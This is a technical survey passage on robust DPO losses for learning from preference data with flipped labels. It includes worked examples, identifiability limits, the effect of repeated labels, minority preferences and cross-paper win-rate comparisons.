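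One label per pair is too little information to choose a sensible weight. The probability of the recorded label is $w\,\sigma(d) + (1-w)\,\sigma(-d)$, a straight line in $w$. Maximising it would set $w$ to 1 whenever the policy favours the label at all and to 0 whenever it leans the other way, even slightly. RW-DPO therefore adds a penalty on $u = -\log w$, which is zero for a fully trusted label:

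$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} \lambda u - \dfrac{u^2}{2a} & \text{if } u \le a\lambda \\[6pt] \dfrac{a\lambda^2}{2} & \text{if } u > a\lambda \end{cases}$$

The penalty rises steeply from $u = 0$, so a label keeps a weight of exactly 1 unless the policy contradicts it by more than a set amount. It then flattens out, which limits the penalty for reversing a label completely. R3M's penalty keeps rising in proportion to the shift, which Luo and colleagues say biases its estimates.

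Training starts with plain DPO, for the first 7% of updates in the language-model experiments. For each later batch, the method does the following:

1. Divide each margin by a robust estimate of the spread of recent margins to get $z$, without subtracting the average. A negative $z$ then always means that the policy contradicts the label.
2. Compute the agreement $m = 2\sigma(z) - 1$, which runs from $-1$ to $1$.
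3. Set $w = 1$ if $m$ is zero or positive. Otherwise set
$$w = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\varpi\,(1-m)}{2|m|(1+\varpi)}\right\}, \qquad \varpi = \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \frac{\log w_{\text{old}}}{a}\right\}$$
and repeat until $w$ settles. $\varpi$ is the slope of the penalty at the previous weight, $w_{\text{old}}$.
4. Update the policy with these weights and the original margins.

Users set $\lambda$ and $a$ indirectly by choosing a cut $c$, which is how far $z$ must fall below zero before a label loses weight, and a saturation weight, below which the penalty is flat. The language-model experiments use a cut of 0.85 and a saturation weight of 0.005, which correspond to $\lambda = 1.34$ and $a = 3.96$. With these values, weights never fall below 0.54, so RW-DPO can remove almost all of a label's influence but cannot reverse the label. Reversal at this cut would require a saturation weight above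 0.173. Luo and colleagues recommend such settings when the flips are likely to be on clear-cut pairs.

### One contradicted pair, worked through

Suppose the policy gives the recorded label a probability of 5%, which is a margin of $-2.94$. In RE-PO, with $\eta = 0.9$, the probability that the label is correct is

$$t = \frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} = \frac{0.045}{0.14} = 0.32$$

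The gradient weight is $0.32 - 0.05 = 0.27$, compared with 0.95 under DPO.

For RW-DPO, suppose the robust spread of the margins is 1, so $z$ equals $d$ and the agreement is $m = 2 \times 0.05 - 1 = -0.9$. The label starts with $w = 1$, so $\varpi = \lambda = 1.34$ and

$$w = \frac{1.34 \times 1.9}{2 \times 0.9 \times 2.34} = 0.60$$

At this lower weight, the slope of the penalty falls to $1.34 + \log(0.60)/3.96 = 1.21$, and the formula gives 0.58. The weight settles at this value, and the gradient weight is then only 0.017.

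RW-DPO's reliability of 0.58 is higher than RE-PO's 0.32, but the label has much less influence in RW-DPO. The two numbers measure different things, because RW-DPO's $w$ acts like $\eta$ in RE-PO, the label's reliability before the policy's probability is taken into account. Using 0.58 as $\eta$ in RE-PO's formula gives $t = 0.067$, barely above the policy's own 0.05. RW-DPO uses the policy's disagreement with the label twice, first to lower the label's reliability and then to judge the label given that reliability.

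| Method | $\sigma(d) = 0.05$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.4$ | $\sigma(d) = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| RE-PO, $\eta = 0.9$ | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| RW-DPO, $c = 0.85$ | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

*Gradient weights. The columns give the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded label.*

RE-PO weakens every label somewhat, while RW-DPO matches DPO unless the policy gives a label a probability below about 30%. In the example, RW-DPO avoids nearly all the damage if the label is flipped, but it loses nearly all of the label's value if the label is correct and the policy has misjudged the pair.

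### When the policy confirms its own errors

All three methods use the policy's margins to estimate which labels are reliable, then use those estimates to train the same policy. If the policy is wrong about some pairs, training can therefore discount the labels that would have corrected it.

Suppose a policy assigns a 99% probability to the wrong response being preferred on every pair, while 90% of the labels are correct. RE-PO starts with $\eta = 0.9$ but gives each correct label a $t$ of only 0.08. The average $t$ is 0.17, so $\eta$ begins to fall. If the policy barely changes, $\eta$ drops below one half after seven batches. From then on, training pushes the policy away from the recorded labels, most of which are right.

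*RE-PO* warns that its method might fail if the starting model is badly misaligned, but reports no such failure in its tests. DPO's margins start at zero, which offers some protection. SimPO's don't, so a bad starting model could distort RE-PO's reliability estimates from the first batch.

PLC-DPO and RW-DPO both begin with a DPO warm-up, as FA-DPO does. PLC-DPO also uses its confidence gate, and it holds the state weights fixed during each policy update because the policy could otherwise lower its loss by changing how it classifies the labels. Both methods standardise margins because margins grow during training. Luo and colleagues found that with a fixed threshold on the original margins, RW-DPO would discount a growing share of the labels. Discounting contradicted labels makes the remaining margins grow further, which would lead RW-DPO to discount even more labels.

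Cho and colleagues removed parts of PLC-DPO to see which ones mattered. They trained a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters on UltraFeedback without adding flips, and averaged its win rate against DPO over four test sets:

| Version | Average win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Full PLC-DPO | 58.97 |
| No tied state | 57.56 |
| No standardised margins | 57.52 |
| Lower weights for uncertain pairs, no reversal or tied state | 53.42 |
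| No flipped state | 51.62 |
| Rescaled margins only | 51.16 |
| No warm-up or gate | 48.93 |

Without the warm-up and gate, PLC-DPO did worse than ordinary DPO, as expected from self-confirmation. The experiment removed both safeguards together, so it doesn't show which one matters more. In a separate test on a seven-billion-parameter model, removing only the warm-up lowered the average win rate slightly, from 58.3% to 57.9%. The gate may therefore account for most of the benefit, although the two tests used different models and sets of prompts. Cho and colleagues chose the four test sets in the table because those sets showed the clearest differences.

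A more direct test is whether PLC-DPO gives a higher flipped weight to labels that the researchers reversed. AUROC measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair gets a higher weight than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. With 20% of labels flipped at random, the AUROC was 0.731, and the weight averaged 0.473 on the flipped pairs and 0.197 on the others. The weight therefore helps identify flips, but because unflipped pairs are four times as common, only about 38% of the total flipped weight fell on the added flips.

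Extending the warm-up to 30% of training left the AUROC almost unchanged at 0.734 and raised the average win rate from 71.0% to 73.6%. With the standard warm-up, only 1.9% of all correction happened in the first fifth of training, so early mistakes had little chance to spread through corrections. The policy could still develop errors later.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the flipped weight predicts where a separately trained reward model disagrees with the label. On 8,000 UltraFeedback pairs kept out of training, it did so with an AUROC of 0.779, which suggests that PLC-DPO doesn't simply repeat the policy's own errors. However, most of the paper's win rates come from the same reward model, so its biases could affect both this check and the main results.

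The results were less favourable when the researchers reversed labels on what they call hard pairs. The AUROC was 0.293 at a 5% flip rate, 0.493 at 20% and 0.592 at 30%. A value below 0.5 means that the flipped pairs tended to look more trustworthy than the rest.

Luo and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on the 1.5-billion-parameter model with random flips and found that its corrections targeted flipped labels no better than chance. With 20% of labels flipped, 20% of the total correction fell on flips, compared with 43% for their own method. They measured PLC-DPO's corrections only on the final policy, after two passes over the data. By then the policy may have learned many of the flipped labels, which would hide any earlier signal. Even so, the result raises the possibility that PLC-DPO helps mainly by limiting how far margins grow rather than by finding flips.

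RW-DPO's corrections are better targeted but far from accurate. In the same experiment, it discounted about 31% of the flipped labels and 11% of the correct ones, and only 40% of the labels it discounted were flips. It did much better in a simulation with a linear reward and flips only on clear-cut pairs. There it found 95% of the flips, and 91% of the labels it discounted were flips. A language model's margins are evidently much less reliable for finding flips than the simulation's, and even with perfect margins, a single label can't reveal a flip on a close pair.

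With 30% of training labels flipped, Luo and colleagues found that PLC-DPO and RW-DPO had much higher win rates than DPO but were worse at recognising preferred responses. Preference accuracy on unmodified test pairs was 65.3% for DPO, 61.0% for PLC-DPO and 61.2% for RW-DPO. If the corrections mainly repaired flipped labels, accuracy should have risen too. Self-confirmation could have lowered it, as could the loss of correct labels on difficult pairs.

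A warm-up helps only if the policy can learn roughly the right preference from the noisy labels. If annotators consistently flip labels in favour of longer responses, DPO learns to prefer longer responses during the warm-up. Labels that favour a better but shorter response then contradict the policy, so the correction discounts them and keeps the biased ones. Luo and colleagues give a similar example for a linear reward, in which flips that depend on the responses' features move DPO towards a wrong direction and RW-DPO stays near that direction.

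## Can a flip be told apart from a genuine preference?

With one label per pair, no amount of data can separate flips from genuine preferences unless the developer assumes something more. The labels determine only $q$, the chance that a recorded label favours a given response, and many combinations of the true preference $p$ and the flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ produce the same $q$. If 74% of the labels on a group of similar pairs favour response A over response B, every row below fits them perfectly:

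| True preference for A ($p$) | Flip probability ($\varepsilon_x$) | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0 | No flips, and about a quarter of the preferences are for B |
| 0.90 | 0.20 | Some genuine dissent and some flips |
| 1.00 | 0.26 | Every preference is for A, and every label for B is a flip |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | Most preferences are for B, and most labels are flips |

The last row is the mirror image of the second. Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ with $1-\varepsilon_x$ in the flip equation gives $\varepsilon_x(1-p) + (1-\varepsilon_x)\,p$, which is $q$ again.

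Directional flips, whose rate depends on the true label, add another unknown. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example in which 70% of labels are recorded as positive and the rest as negative. This could happen if every true label is positive and 30% of them flip, or if 70% of true labels are positive and flips affect 10% of those and 23.3% of the negative ones.

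The problem is worst when every pair has its own unrestricted $\varepsilon_x$. Any reward function that never gives two responses the same score can be scaled up until every margin is at least 10 in size. If $\varepsilon_x$ is then set to 0 for each label that agrees with the reward and to 1 for each label that doesn't, the model gives every recorded label a probability above 0.9999. A reward that prefers gibberish can therefore fit the data as well as a sensible one.

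### What each method assumes instead

According to *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (2023), researchers can either constrain the model or collect several labels per item. The robust losses constrain the model.

FA-DPO computes every flip probability from the same seven fitted numbers, so it cannot set each label's probability independently. Because negating all seven gives the opposite flip probabilities, the method still needs its DPO warm-up to favour the correct version.

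RW-DPO allows a separate reliability for each label and penalises low reliability. Luo and colleagues point out that the penalty applies to every label treated as reversed and is zero for labels treated as correct. If 4,000 of 20,000 labels are flips, the correct solution reverses those 4,000, while its mirror image reverses the other 16,000. The penalty is therefore smaller for the correct solution as long as most labels are right. But training improves whichever solution it starts near, so RW-DPO also needs a starting policy near the correct one.

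PLC-DPO has no such penalty and depends on the policy's margins after the warm-up. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that these margins can be misleading when the policy and its reference share systematic errors.

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it |
|---|---|
| The developer knows the flip rate, and it is below one half | rDPO, corrected likelihood |
| All pairs share one flip rate below one half | symmetric losses, Dr. DPO at its default setting |
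| A few numbers describe all the flips | FA-DPO, RE-PO |
| Most labels are right, so distrust should be costly | RW-DPO |
| The policy already points the right way when correction starts | FA-DPO, RE-PO, PLC-DPO, RW-DPO |
| Some labels are known to be correct | CleanRM, perplexity-aware correction |

Flips can mislead the policy even when most labels in the whole dataset are right. Suppose 60% of the labels are flipped in one quarter of the pairs and none are flipped elsewhere. The overall flip rate is only 15%, but if the policy can distinguish that quarter from the rest, perhaps by topic or length, it learns the reverse of the true preference there. A correction that relies on the policy would then treat the correct labels in that quarter as the flips.

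Im and Grigas show how much depends on such assumptions when flips can be directional. Their upper bound on the extra error from training on noisy labels has one term that shrinks as the dataset grows and another that stays at three times the largest sum of the two flip probabilities. This bound is very loose, since a sum of 0.1 allows up to 30 percentage points of extra error. Their lower bound on the error, mentioned earlier, holds even if the data contain anchor points, examples whose true label is certain. An anchor point reveals the flip rate on that example, which helps with other examples only if they have the same rate.

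### The limit for a single label

Knowing the true rewards wouldn't be enough either. Suppose the true margin between two responses has size $|d|$. A correct label favours the higher-reward response with probability $\sigma(|d|)$, and a flipped one does so with probability $1-\sigma(|d|)$. If flips and correct labels are equally likely beforehand, the best rule is to call a label flipped whenever it contradicts the rewards. Luo and colleagues prove that the error rate is then

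$$\frac{1}{1+e^{|d|}}$$

which is 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3. No method can do better from one label.

Even odds are pessimistic about the labels. When flips are less common, many of the labels that contradict the rewards are genuine, because annotators sometimes really do prefer the lower-reward response:

| True margin | Error at even odds | Flips among contradicting labels, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | Flips among contradicting labels, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
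|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 23% | 40% |
| 2.2 | 10% | 50% | 69% |
| 3 | 5% | 69% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 94% | 97% |

A label that contradicts the rewards is more likely to be a flip than a genuine preference only when the reward margin exceeds $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. This threshold is 1.4 at a flip rate of 20% and 2.2 at 10%. For pairs with smaller margins, reversing every label that contradicts the rewards would introduce more errors than it fixed, even with perfect knowledge of the rewards.

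Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder than judging one label. If all $n$ pairs have the same margin $|d|$, the expected number of mistakes is about $n\,e^{-|d|}$, which falls to one when the margin reaches $\log n$. For 60,000 pairs, that margin is 11, which means annotators would truly prefer the worse response about once in 60,000 comparisons. Human agreement of 60% to 80% implies far smaller margins on most pairs.

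The theorem's two parts have different conditions, but both assume that labels are independent given the margins and the set of flips, and that each pair is either definitely flipped or definitely not.

- If every margin is at least $(1+\kappa)\log n$ for some fixed $\kappa > 0$, someone who knows the true rewards recovers all the flips with a probability that approaches one as the dataset grows.
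- If each label has an even chance of being a flip, and a fixed share of pairs have margins below some constant, every method's chance of recovering all the flips goes to zero. With only 100 pairs at a margin of 3, it is already below 1%.

These results are about identifying flipped labels, which a developer doesn't need to do to learn the rewards. With the right $\varepsilon$ and enough data, the corrected likelihood recovers the margin of 2.20 from a 74-to-26 split, although it can't be used to tell which of the 26 labels are flips. Being unable to identify flips matters most for methods that reverse or delete individual labels.

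Luo and colleagues also prove that RW-DPO can recover the direction of a reward and the clear-cut flips when a fixed share of labels is flipped. R3M's theorem excludes this case. But the proof assumes a linear reward with a fixed number of features, margins that grow faster than $\log n$, few close pairs and a starting fit whose direction becomes exact. It also requires the threshold for distrusting a label to shrink towards zero. The settings in the language-model experiments don't meet these conditions.

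The guarantee covers the reward's direction, which reflects the features people value, but not its scale, which reflects how consistently they choose the better response. Clear-cut pairs show the direction, but the scale can be estimated only from close pairs. Flips among close pairs look like ordinary inconsistency, so they make annotators seem less consistent than they are. Luo and colleagues note that this biases every estimate of the scale, including their own.

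### What repeated labels add

Asking more people about the same pair reduces error if their mistakes are independent. If each of three annotators errs 20% of the time, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

$$3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

So the majority errs about 10% of the time. With five annotators, the rate falls to 6%.

Repeated labels can also be used to estimate how noisy the labels are. Liu, Cheng and Zhang prove that three independent labels per item are both necessary and sufficient to determine the two flip probabilities for that item, provided the labels carry some information about the truth. Three are needed because there are three unknowns, $p$ and the two flip probabilities. One label gives one observable frequency (how often it is positive), two labels give two (how often both are positive and how often they split), and three labels give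 three. These frequencies also fit a mirror-image solution in which most labels are wrong, so someone still has to assume that most labels are right.

The theorem requires all three labels to describe the same true answer, and preferences may not meet that condition. When annotators classify a photograph, the true answer stays fixed, so repeated labels can expose flips. Under Bradley-Terry, each annotator forms a fresh preference, so every new label favours a given response with probability $q$, independently of the others. A million labels would give a precise estimate of $q$, but we still couldn't determine $p$ and $\varepsilon_x$ separately.

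Where the theorem applies, the labels of similar items can replace repeated labels of the same item. In classification data, over 99% of examples shared a true label with their two nearest neighbours when similarity was measured with a network trained on clean labels. The share was mostly around 80% with a network trained on noisy labels. Preference pairs are harder to match, because two pairs can have nearly identical prompts but quite different responses.

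If the aim is only to train a good reward model, labeling more pairs once is better than labeling fewer pairs repeatedly. By the earlier measure of effective dataset size, 100,000 single labels with 20% flips are equivalent to at most 36,000 clean ones. Using the same number of labels to have three annotators judge each of 33,000 pairs lowers the error rate to 10%, but is equivalent to only about 21,000 clean pairs. Repeated labels are more useful for a test set, or for a sample used to measure the flip rate.

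No number of repeats removes a mistake that every annotator makes. Suppose each person errs 20% of the time, but on 5% of all pairs everyone falls for the same thing, such as the non-working web addresses in HH-RLHF:

| Annotators per pair | Majority error, independent mistakes | Majority error, 5% of pairs fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10% | 11% |
| 5 | 6% | 8% |
| Very many | 0% | 5% |

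When every annotator prefers the wrong answer, the labels look the same as unanimous labels for the right one. If more annotators make the same mistake, it becomes harder to find, because the pair then looks like one of the most reliable in the dataset.

### Checking a subset

Removing shared mistakes requires information that the original annotators didn't have. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected this information for part of a dataset of 40 million pairs and used it to clean the rest.

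In the first stage, human annotators verified a set of "gold" labels. They had to check factual claims with a search engine and test code by having a language model run it. Other language models then labelled a larger "silver" set, with similar gold examples in their prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and looked for new pairs resembling its mistakes. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs.

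The second stage used no further human work. If the best reward model from the first stage agreed with a pair's existing label, the pair was kept. Otherwise, language models judged it again. A separate reward model trained only on human-verified labels provided another check. The second stage kept 26 million pairs for training and discarded 14 million.

In the first-round experiments, verification mattered more than another human opinion. The starting reward model scored 71.0 on average across the benchmarks. Adding pairs that people had checked by reading only the conversation and the two responses raised the score to 71.4. Giving the checkers a description of what the prompt called for raised it to 72.1, and the full procedure with outside tools raised it to 74.2. In a related test, filtering by language models alone added 0.1 points, which could be chance. Showing the models verified examples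 added another 0.9 points.

The discarded pairs are some evidence that the process found real flips. When the researchers reversed the discarded labels that conflicted with human judgment and added those pairs to the training data, the eight-billion-parameter model's average rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Random reversals would be unlikely to help. But most of the original labels in the second stage came from AI judges, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the process would find human annotators' mistakes.

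### Do corrections erase minority preferences?

Anyone who corrects improbable labels risks removing genuine preferences that happen to be uncommon. Suppose no labels are flipped and 10% of people prefer response B. A corrected likelihood that assumes a 10% flip rate infers

$$\hat p = \frac{0.9 - 0.1}{1 - 0.2} = 1$$

The method treats the majority's preference as unanimous, erasing the 10% who prefer B. If 20% preferred B, it would cut their share to 12.5%. This is a realistic danger because most disagreement in MultiPref reflects taste.

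An improbable label can also reflect a preference that no reward could represent. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* that Bradley-Terry assumes transitive preferences, while people's choices sometimes form cycles. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, any set of scores must contradict at least one of those labels, though all three are sincere.

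Some methods, such as PLC-DPO, try to treat disagreement differently from error. On MultiPref, PLC-DPO's average weight for the tied state was 0.081 when annotators were unanimous, 0.090 when they diverged and 0.100 when most called the pair a tie. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the method captures human disagreement. The weight does rise as expected, but only by one or two hundredths, which hardly changes how the policy treats a contested pair.

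The main reply to the objection is that plain DPO doesn't protect minorities either. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that when people have different rewards, DPO ranks responses by their Borda count, the chance that a random annotator prefers the response to a random alternative. Strong preferences affect this count only up to a point, because a person's chance of choosing a response can't exceed 1, however large the reward gap.

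In one of their examples, three equally large groups rate summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

Short and long summaries have the highest average reward. But annotators choose medium summaries over either one 50.3% of the time, so DPO ranks medium first, even though no group strongly favours it. The labels would look the same if everyone had the same rewards, with medium summaries valued 0.013 more than the others. Shirali and colleagues prove in general that no method can learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous labels.

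Noise can change which group's favourite DPO ranks higher. In another example, two equally large groups have different favourites among three responses. Halving all the reward gaps, which makes every annotator's choices more random, reverses DPO's ranking of the two favourites, even though no annotator's ranking of the responses changes. Uniform flips wouldn't reverse it, because they shrink every Borda count towards one half by the same factor. Directional flips could, and in the earlier example they turned a 55% majority for short responses into a recorded minority.

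Leaving flips in the data also distorts estimates of how large a minority is. In the running example, 26 of 100 labels favour the lower-reward response, but only 8 of them record a true preference. The other 18 are flips, so a developer who used these labels to serve that minority would be responding mostly to mistakes.

Knowing who gave each label would help with both problems. With two labels from the same person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much rewards vary across people and partly correct DPO for it. With labels from every type of user on every pair, they can construct a loss that learns the best policy for the average reward. This loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and they prove that no loss of this kind can also learn from the remaining pairs and still reach that policy. Using all the data would require a separate reward model for each type.

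Without such information, the risk of erasing genuine preferences depends on the size of the minority. At a 10% flip rate, only a quarter of the labels that contradict a 75% majority are flips, so a method should leave those labels unchanged. RW-DPO mostly does, because it acts only on strong contradictions. When the majority is 95%, about two thirds of the contradicting labels are flips, so reversing them all would correct about two flips for every genuine preference it erased.

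## Which losses hold up when labels are flipped at random?

Most robust losses have higher win rates than plain DPO when researchers flip labels at random. Label smoothing (cDPO) is the main exception. Results for the other losses vary across published tests, and much of their lead over DPO exists even when researchers add no flips.

In the standard test, researchers take a preference dataset, treat its labels as correct, and swap the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. They train each loss on the same altered copy. Some then measure preference accuracy on held-out pairs with unaltered labels, but most report a win rate, for which a judge compares the trained policy's answers with those of a comparison model. Four papers from 2026 used this design with quite different settings:

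| | Policy | Training data | β and passes | Judge | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-3-1.7B | HH, TL;DR | 0.1 (HH) or 0.5 (TL;DR), three passes | GPT-5, 1,000 prompts | the model before preference training |
| Cho and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | UltraFeedback | 0.01, one pass | a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, 80 prompts | DPO on the original labels |
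| Luo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs | 0.01, two passes | the same reward model, 2,000 prompts | DPO on the original labels |
| Liu, Yang and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | about 27,000 safety pairs | 0.1, one pass | GPT-4.1 mini, asked which answer is safer | the dataset's chosen response |

None of the four tested FA-DPO, SymPO or Hölder-DPO.

### Win rates as flips increase

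Wang, Liu and colleagues searched for the best setting of every robust loss at every flip rate, which gives the older losses a fair chance. Averaged over their two models and two datasets, the win rates were:

| Loss | No added flips | 20% added | 40% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.7 | 69.7 | 59.7 |
| cDPO | 73.7 | 68.0 | 59.8 |
| IPO | 81.5 | 79.3 | 69.9 |
| rDPO | 84.3 | 79.5 | 75.0 |
| Dr. DPO | 84.5 | 82.6 | 75.8 |
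| UDPO | 86.3 | 85.0 | 76.8 |

UDPO, the corrected likelihood, had the best average at each flip rate, but at 40% it led Dr. DPO by only one point. On TL;DR with the Llama model, Dr. DPO scored 82.9% at that rate, against 77.2% for UDPO. Label smoothing did not improve on DPO.

The comparison by Luo and colleagues has the most careful statistics of the four, with three training runs for each entry. They gave cDPO and rDPO the true flip rate. A win rate of 50% means a policy is as good as one trained with DPO on the original labels.

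| Loss | No added flips | 10% added | 20% added | 30% added | Preference accuracy at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

The win rates of PLC-DPO and RW-DPO, which estimate the reliability of each label, did not fall as flips increased. RW-DPO's apparent improvement at 30% is within the variation between runs (a standard deviation of 2.9 points). The ranking in the last column is almost the reverse of the ranking by win rate. cDPO was the best at recognising the preferred response but wrote the worst responses, so which loss looks robust depends on the metric.

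Cho and colleagues tested more losses on fewer prompts. With 5%, 10%, 20% and 30% of labels flipped, PLC-DPO's win rates were 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9%. ROPO, which filters out high-loss pairs, came second with 55.6%, 55.0%, 65.0% and 56.9%. With 30% flipped, RE-PO had fallen to 38.8%, Dr. DPO to 33.8% and rDPO to 26.9%.

With 80 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near one half is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{80}} = 0.056$$

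or 5.6 points. ROPO's jump of ten points when the flip rate doubled from 10% to 20% is therefore probably chance, and no single lead of PLC-DPO over ROPO is conclusive. Their lead over rDPO at 30% is too large to dismiss this way. Training runs add further variation. In a separate check without added flips, plain DPO trained with three different seeds averaged only 41.3% against a fixed DPO model on these prompts, with a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Two equally good policies should average 50%.

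On safety data, CompassDPO and Dr. DPO had much higher win rates than the other losses. Liu, Yang and colleagues report that CompassDPO's win rate fell from 59.9% with no added flips to 55.1% with 30%, Dr. DPO's from 57.4% to 52.9%, and DPO's from 44.2% to 41.8%. The remaining losses stayed within 2.5 points of DPO throughout.

DPO lost the fewest points of these three, mainly because it had gained little over the 40.2% that Pythia scored before any preference training. Rates of unsafe answers show the damage better. A safety classifier judged 57% of the DPO policy's answers to attack prompts unsafe without added flips and 69% when 30% of the labels were flipped. For CompassDPO, the rates were 13% and 22%.

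### Where the papers disagree

Cho and colleagues also flipped labels in two other datasets, Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k, and compared each loss with DPO trained on the same flipped labels. These results make it possible to set the four papers side by side at a flip rate of 20%:

| Loss | Wang, Liu and colleagues | Cho and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Liu, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
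| cDPO | −1.7 | – | −5.1 | +0.7 |
| rDPO | +9.9 | −7.7 | +4.9 | +0.9 |
| Dr. DPO | +12.9 | +1.2 | – | +11.7 |
| RE-PO | – | −0.6 | – | – |
| ROPO | – | +9.3 | – | – |
| PLC-DPO | – | +8.5 | +12.5 | – |
| UDPO | +15.3 | – | – | – |
| RW-DPO | – | – | +12.0 | – |
| CompassDPO | – | – | – | +13.4 |

*Win rate in percentage points above or below DPO trained on the same flipped labels. The second column averages Nectar-60k and ORPO-mix-40k. Sizes are only roughly comparable between columns, because the comparison models differ.*

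The paper's own method is first or within a point of first in every column. The results for the older losses are more informative, since researchers with no stake in the outcome tested them in several papers.

rDPO varies the most, and part of the conflict may be a matter of names. Cho and colleagues credit their "rDPO" baseline to a 2024 paper on separating length from quality in DPO, which is a different method from the debiased loss. It is unclear which of the two they ran, so their negative result shouldn't count for much against the debiased loss.

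The size of β probably explains more. Suppose training has raised one response's probability relative to another's by a factor of about 500 million. With $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 2, and DPO gives the pair a gradient weight of 0.12 if the label favours the response whose relative probability rose and 0.88 if it favours the other. With $\beta = 0.01$ the margin is 0.2, and the weights are 0.45 and 0.55. When margins are this small, a loss that depends on them weights all pairs almost equally. rDPO then multiplies all the gradients by nearly the same number, and cDPO does the same with a smaller number. The AdamW optimiser largely cancels such constant factors.

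The one-pass results of Luo and colleagues, who used $\beta = 0.01$, fit this account. With 20% of labels flipped, DPO and rDPO both had a win rate of 30.1%, and cDPO had 29.5%. After a second pass enlarged the margins, the win rates were 41.7% for DPO, 46.6% for rDPO and 36.6% for cDPO. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO divide each margin by the typical spread of margins, so $\beta$ cancels out of their corrections, and both had already reached about 40% after one pass. ROPO's filter depends only on how pairs rank by loss, so a small $\beta$ doesn't disable it either. In the tests at $\beta = 0.01$, the methods that succeeded were those whose corrections don't depend on the raw size of the margins.

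This can't explain the safety test, where rDPO barely helped Pythia even though β was 0.1. In the same paper, without added flips, rDPO beat DPO by 7 to 13 points on three larger models. Liu, Yang and colleagues used the settings each baseline's paper recommends, and one fixed setting may suit some models better than others.

The results for cDPO conflict much less. On the three larger models in the safety paper, cDPO scored 0.8, 9.7 and 8.2 points below DPO. Theory predicts this, because smoothing shrinks margins that flips have already shrunk. The same effect explains why cDPO did worst when researchers supplied the true flip rate. At a 30% flip rate, flips and smoothing together leave only 16% of a preference probability's original distance from one half. Wang, Liu and colleagues let their search choose a smoothing rate as low as 10%, which limits the harm.

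ROPO came second in PLC-DPO's noise test but last in the same paper's largest comparison. That comparison covers 57 combinations of dataset, model and set of test prompts, with models of seven or eight billion parameters, no added flips, and DPO trained on the same data as the opponent:

| Loss | UltraFeedback | HH-Golden | Nectar-60k | ORPO-mix-40k | All 57 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PLC-DPO | 60.7 | 74.3 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 60.5 |
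| rDPO | 45.4 | 78.9 | 49.2 | 48.1 | 55.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 50.2 | 52.7 | 48.5 | 49.2 | 50.3 |
| RE-PO | 48.0 | 50.4 | 49.9 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| ROPO | 59.6 | 39.0 | 34.6 | 48.9 | 46.7 |

ROPO nearly matched PLC-DPO on UltraFeedback, the dataset used in the noise test, but lost badly on HH-Golden and Nectar-60k. Adding flips reversed its position on Nectar-60k. In a smaller test on that dataset with a single model, its win rate rose from 25.9% without added flips to 56.5% at 20% and 69.3% at 30%. ROPO's filter removes a fifth of the data, which should do more harm when most of the removed labels are right, but that loss can hardly explain a win rate of 25.9%. ROPO also marks every newly generated answer as rejected, which may add to the harm on a dataset like this.

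In the overall averages, PLC-DPO's lead over DPO comes entirely from two of the four datasets, and rDPO's second place comes from HH-Golden alone.

Win rates also depend on the comparison model. A policy's win rate against a fixed opponent should fall as its training labels get worse, but it can rise against DPO trained on the same flipped labels because that opponent gets worse too. For example, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO on Nectar-60k rose from 50.0% to 72.3% as flips increased from none to 30%, which doesn't mean that the flips improved PLC-DPO's policy.

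Judges agree more on the direction of the gains than on their size. Cho and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge answers from a seven-billion-parameter model trained without added flips. On the 80 prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate against DPO was 76.9% under the reward model and 61.3% under Claude, while ROPO's was 71.9% under the reward model and 55.0% under Claude. For models trained with 40% of labels flipped, Wang, Liu and colleagues asked three people to judge answers to 100 prompts. These judges gave UDPO 67.6% and DPO 62.6%, a 5-point lead, compared with a 9-point lead when GPT-5 was the judge.

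### Gains without added flips

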